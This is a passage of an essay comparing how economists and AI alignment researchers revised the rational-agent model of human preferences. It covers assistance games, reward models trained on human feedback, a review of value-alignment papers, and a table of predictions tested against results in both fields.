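In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticise attempts to repair preferences by removing the bad ones. An economist who discards choices made under addiction needs a view of what counts as addiction, which preferences cannot supply. Edelman and colleagues also think that written principles are not enough. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could justify giving the answers, refusing or explaining the ideas. They want machines to represent what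 people value and why. To learn this, an interviewer might ask someone what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. Edelman and colleagues admit that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few working systems.

By 2022, AI developers usually took a simpler approach. They asked people which of two answers they preferred, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and then trained a language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The reward model typically relies on the noise formula. Unlike in an assistance game, the people do not act alongside the machine, and the machine does not explicitly track its uncertainty about what they want.

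Lawrence Chan, who led the bandit study, reviewed it in 2026 and found that hardly anyone in AI safety had built on it. Chan still thought it was important to account for people who are learning what they like, but concluded that assistance games had proved too hard to apply to large models and had not been very fruitful as theory. The second judgement may be too harsh, given AssistanceZero and the two theoretical papers from 2026, but these came after the simpler method had become standard.

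*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the economists' model survived in 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these papers, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation and 79% never said what they meant by values. The sample favours this result, because Smart and colleagues found the papers through citations of four well-known works that are mostly about training on human feedback. Still, the review suggests that much of the field adopted a version of the rational-agent model without much debate about whether to repair or replace it.

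### New predictions in both fields

Some of the economists' revisions pass Lakatos's test of predicting new facts. Prospect theory was based on choices between gambles, so the experiment with free mugs tested loss aversion in a new setting. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested Laibson's theory in the Philippines by offering bank customers an account that restricted withdrawals and paid no extra interest, and about 28% accepted. The table lists these results beside the closest equivalents in research on machines that help people.

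| Revision | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McFadden's noise formula | 6.3% of work trips will use BART | 6.2% did, partly because errors in the forecast offset each other |
| Loss aversion | People will value a mug more once they own it | Median values of $7.12 for owners and $3.12 for others |
| Present bias | Some people will choose to restrict their own spending | About 28% of the bank's customers did |
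| Prospect theory in robots | It will predict people's choices around robots better than noisy rationality | Confirmed in user studies by Kwon and colleagues |
| Teaching in assistance games | People will act differently when someone is learning from them | They did, but a robot that expected teaching understood them no better |
| Assistance games with imitated people | An assistant trained on simulated people will help real ones | 16 people needed fewer actions to build a house |

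Economics was clearly progressive for a time, though economists still argue about how much of the mug result is due to loss aversion. Its later record is weaker. A commentary on Peterson and colleagues' study, quoted by the NOMIS Foundation, describes the decades after prospect theory as "theoretical fragmentation, redundancy, and stagnation". Some parameters have also failed to carry over from one experiment to another. Berg and Gigerenzer report Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked's complaint that a leading model of fairness needed very different parameter values in different experiments.

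Assistance games have a much shorter list of successes, and the clearest one relied on theory from economics. Most results in the field are theorems or simulations, which cannot confirm a prediction about real people. Lakatos's test applies only to the models of people inside assistance games, not to assistance games as a statement of what to build. On this evidence, those models are largely untested, which is different from degenerating. The newer accounts of value have even less of a record.

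Step-by-step repair therefore looks like a reasonable choice for economics, especially since Peterson and colleagues' best interpretable model reuses parts of earlier repairs. The rational-agent model was also a useful starting point for research on assistance games, but that research has not yet tested enough repairs on real people to show whether they will work as well there.

### How long each field had

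Economists were slow to absorb Allais's finding. He published it in 1953, but prospect theory did not appear until 1979, and Laibson's model of present bias not until 1997. In 1998 Rabin still had to argue that more realistic psychology would improve mainstream economics. Assistance games were ten years old in 2026. Ten years after Allais published his finding, in 1963, Samuelson was replying to Friedman and prospect theory was still 16 years away.

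AI researchers can build on the economists' results. In 2016, the year of the first paper on assistance games, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman already had a program that inferred preferences from present-biased behaviour. But AI researchers also have less time. Economists could argue for decades while people went on shopping and saving much as before, whereas AI developers needed a way to train their products and had settled on one by 2022.

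Faster computers help with simulations and proofs, but researchers studying how people learn their own tastes, or whether they later regret accepting a machine's advice, still have to wait for those changes to happen. Even Chan's bandit study, which used only simulated people, took 19 months from the first idea to publication.
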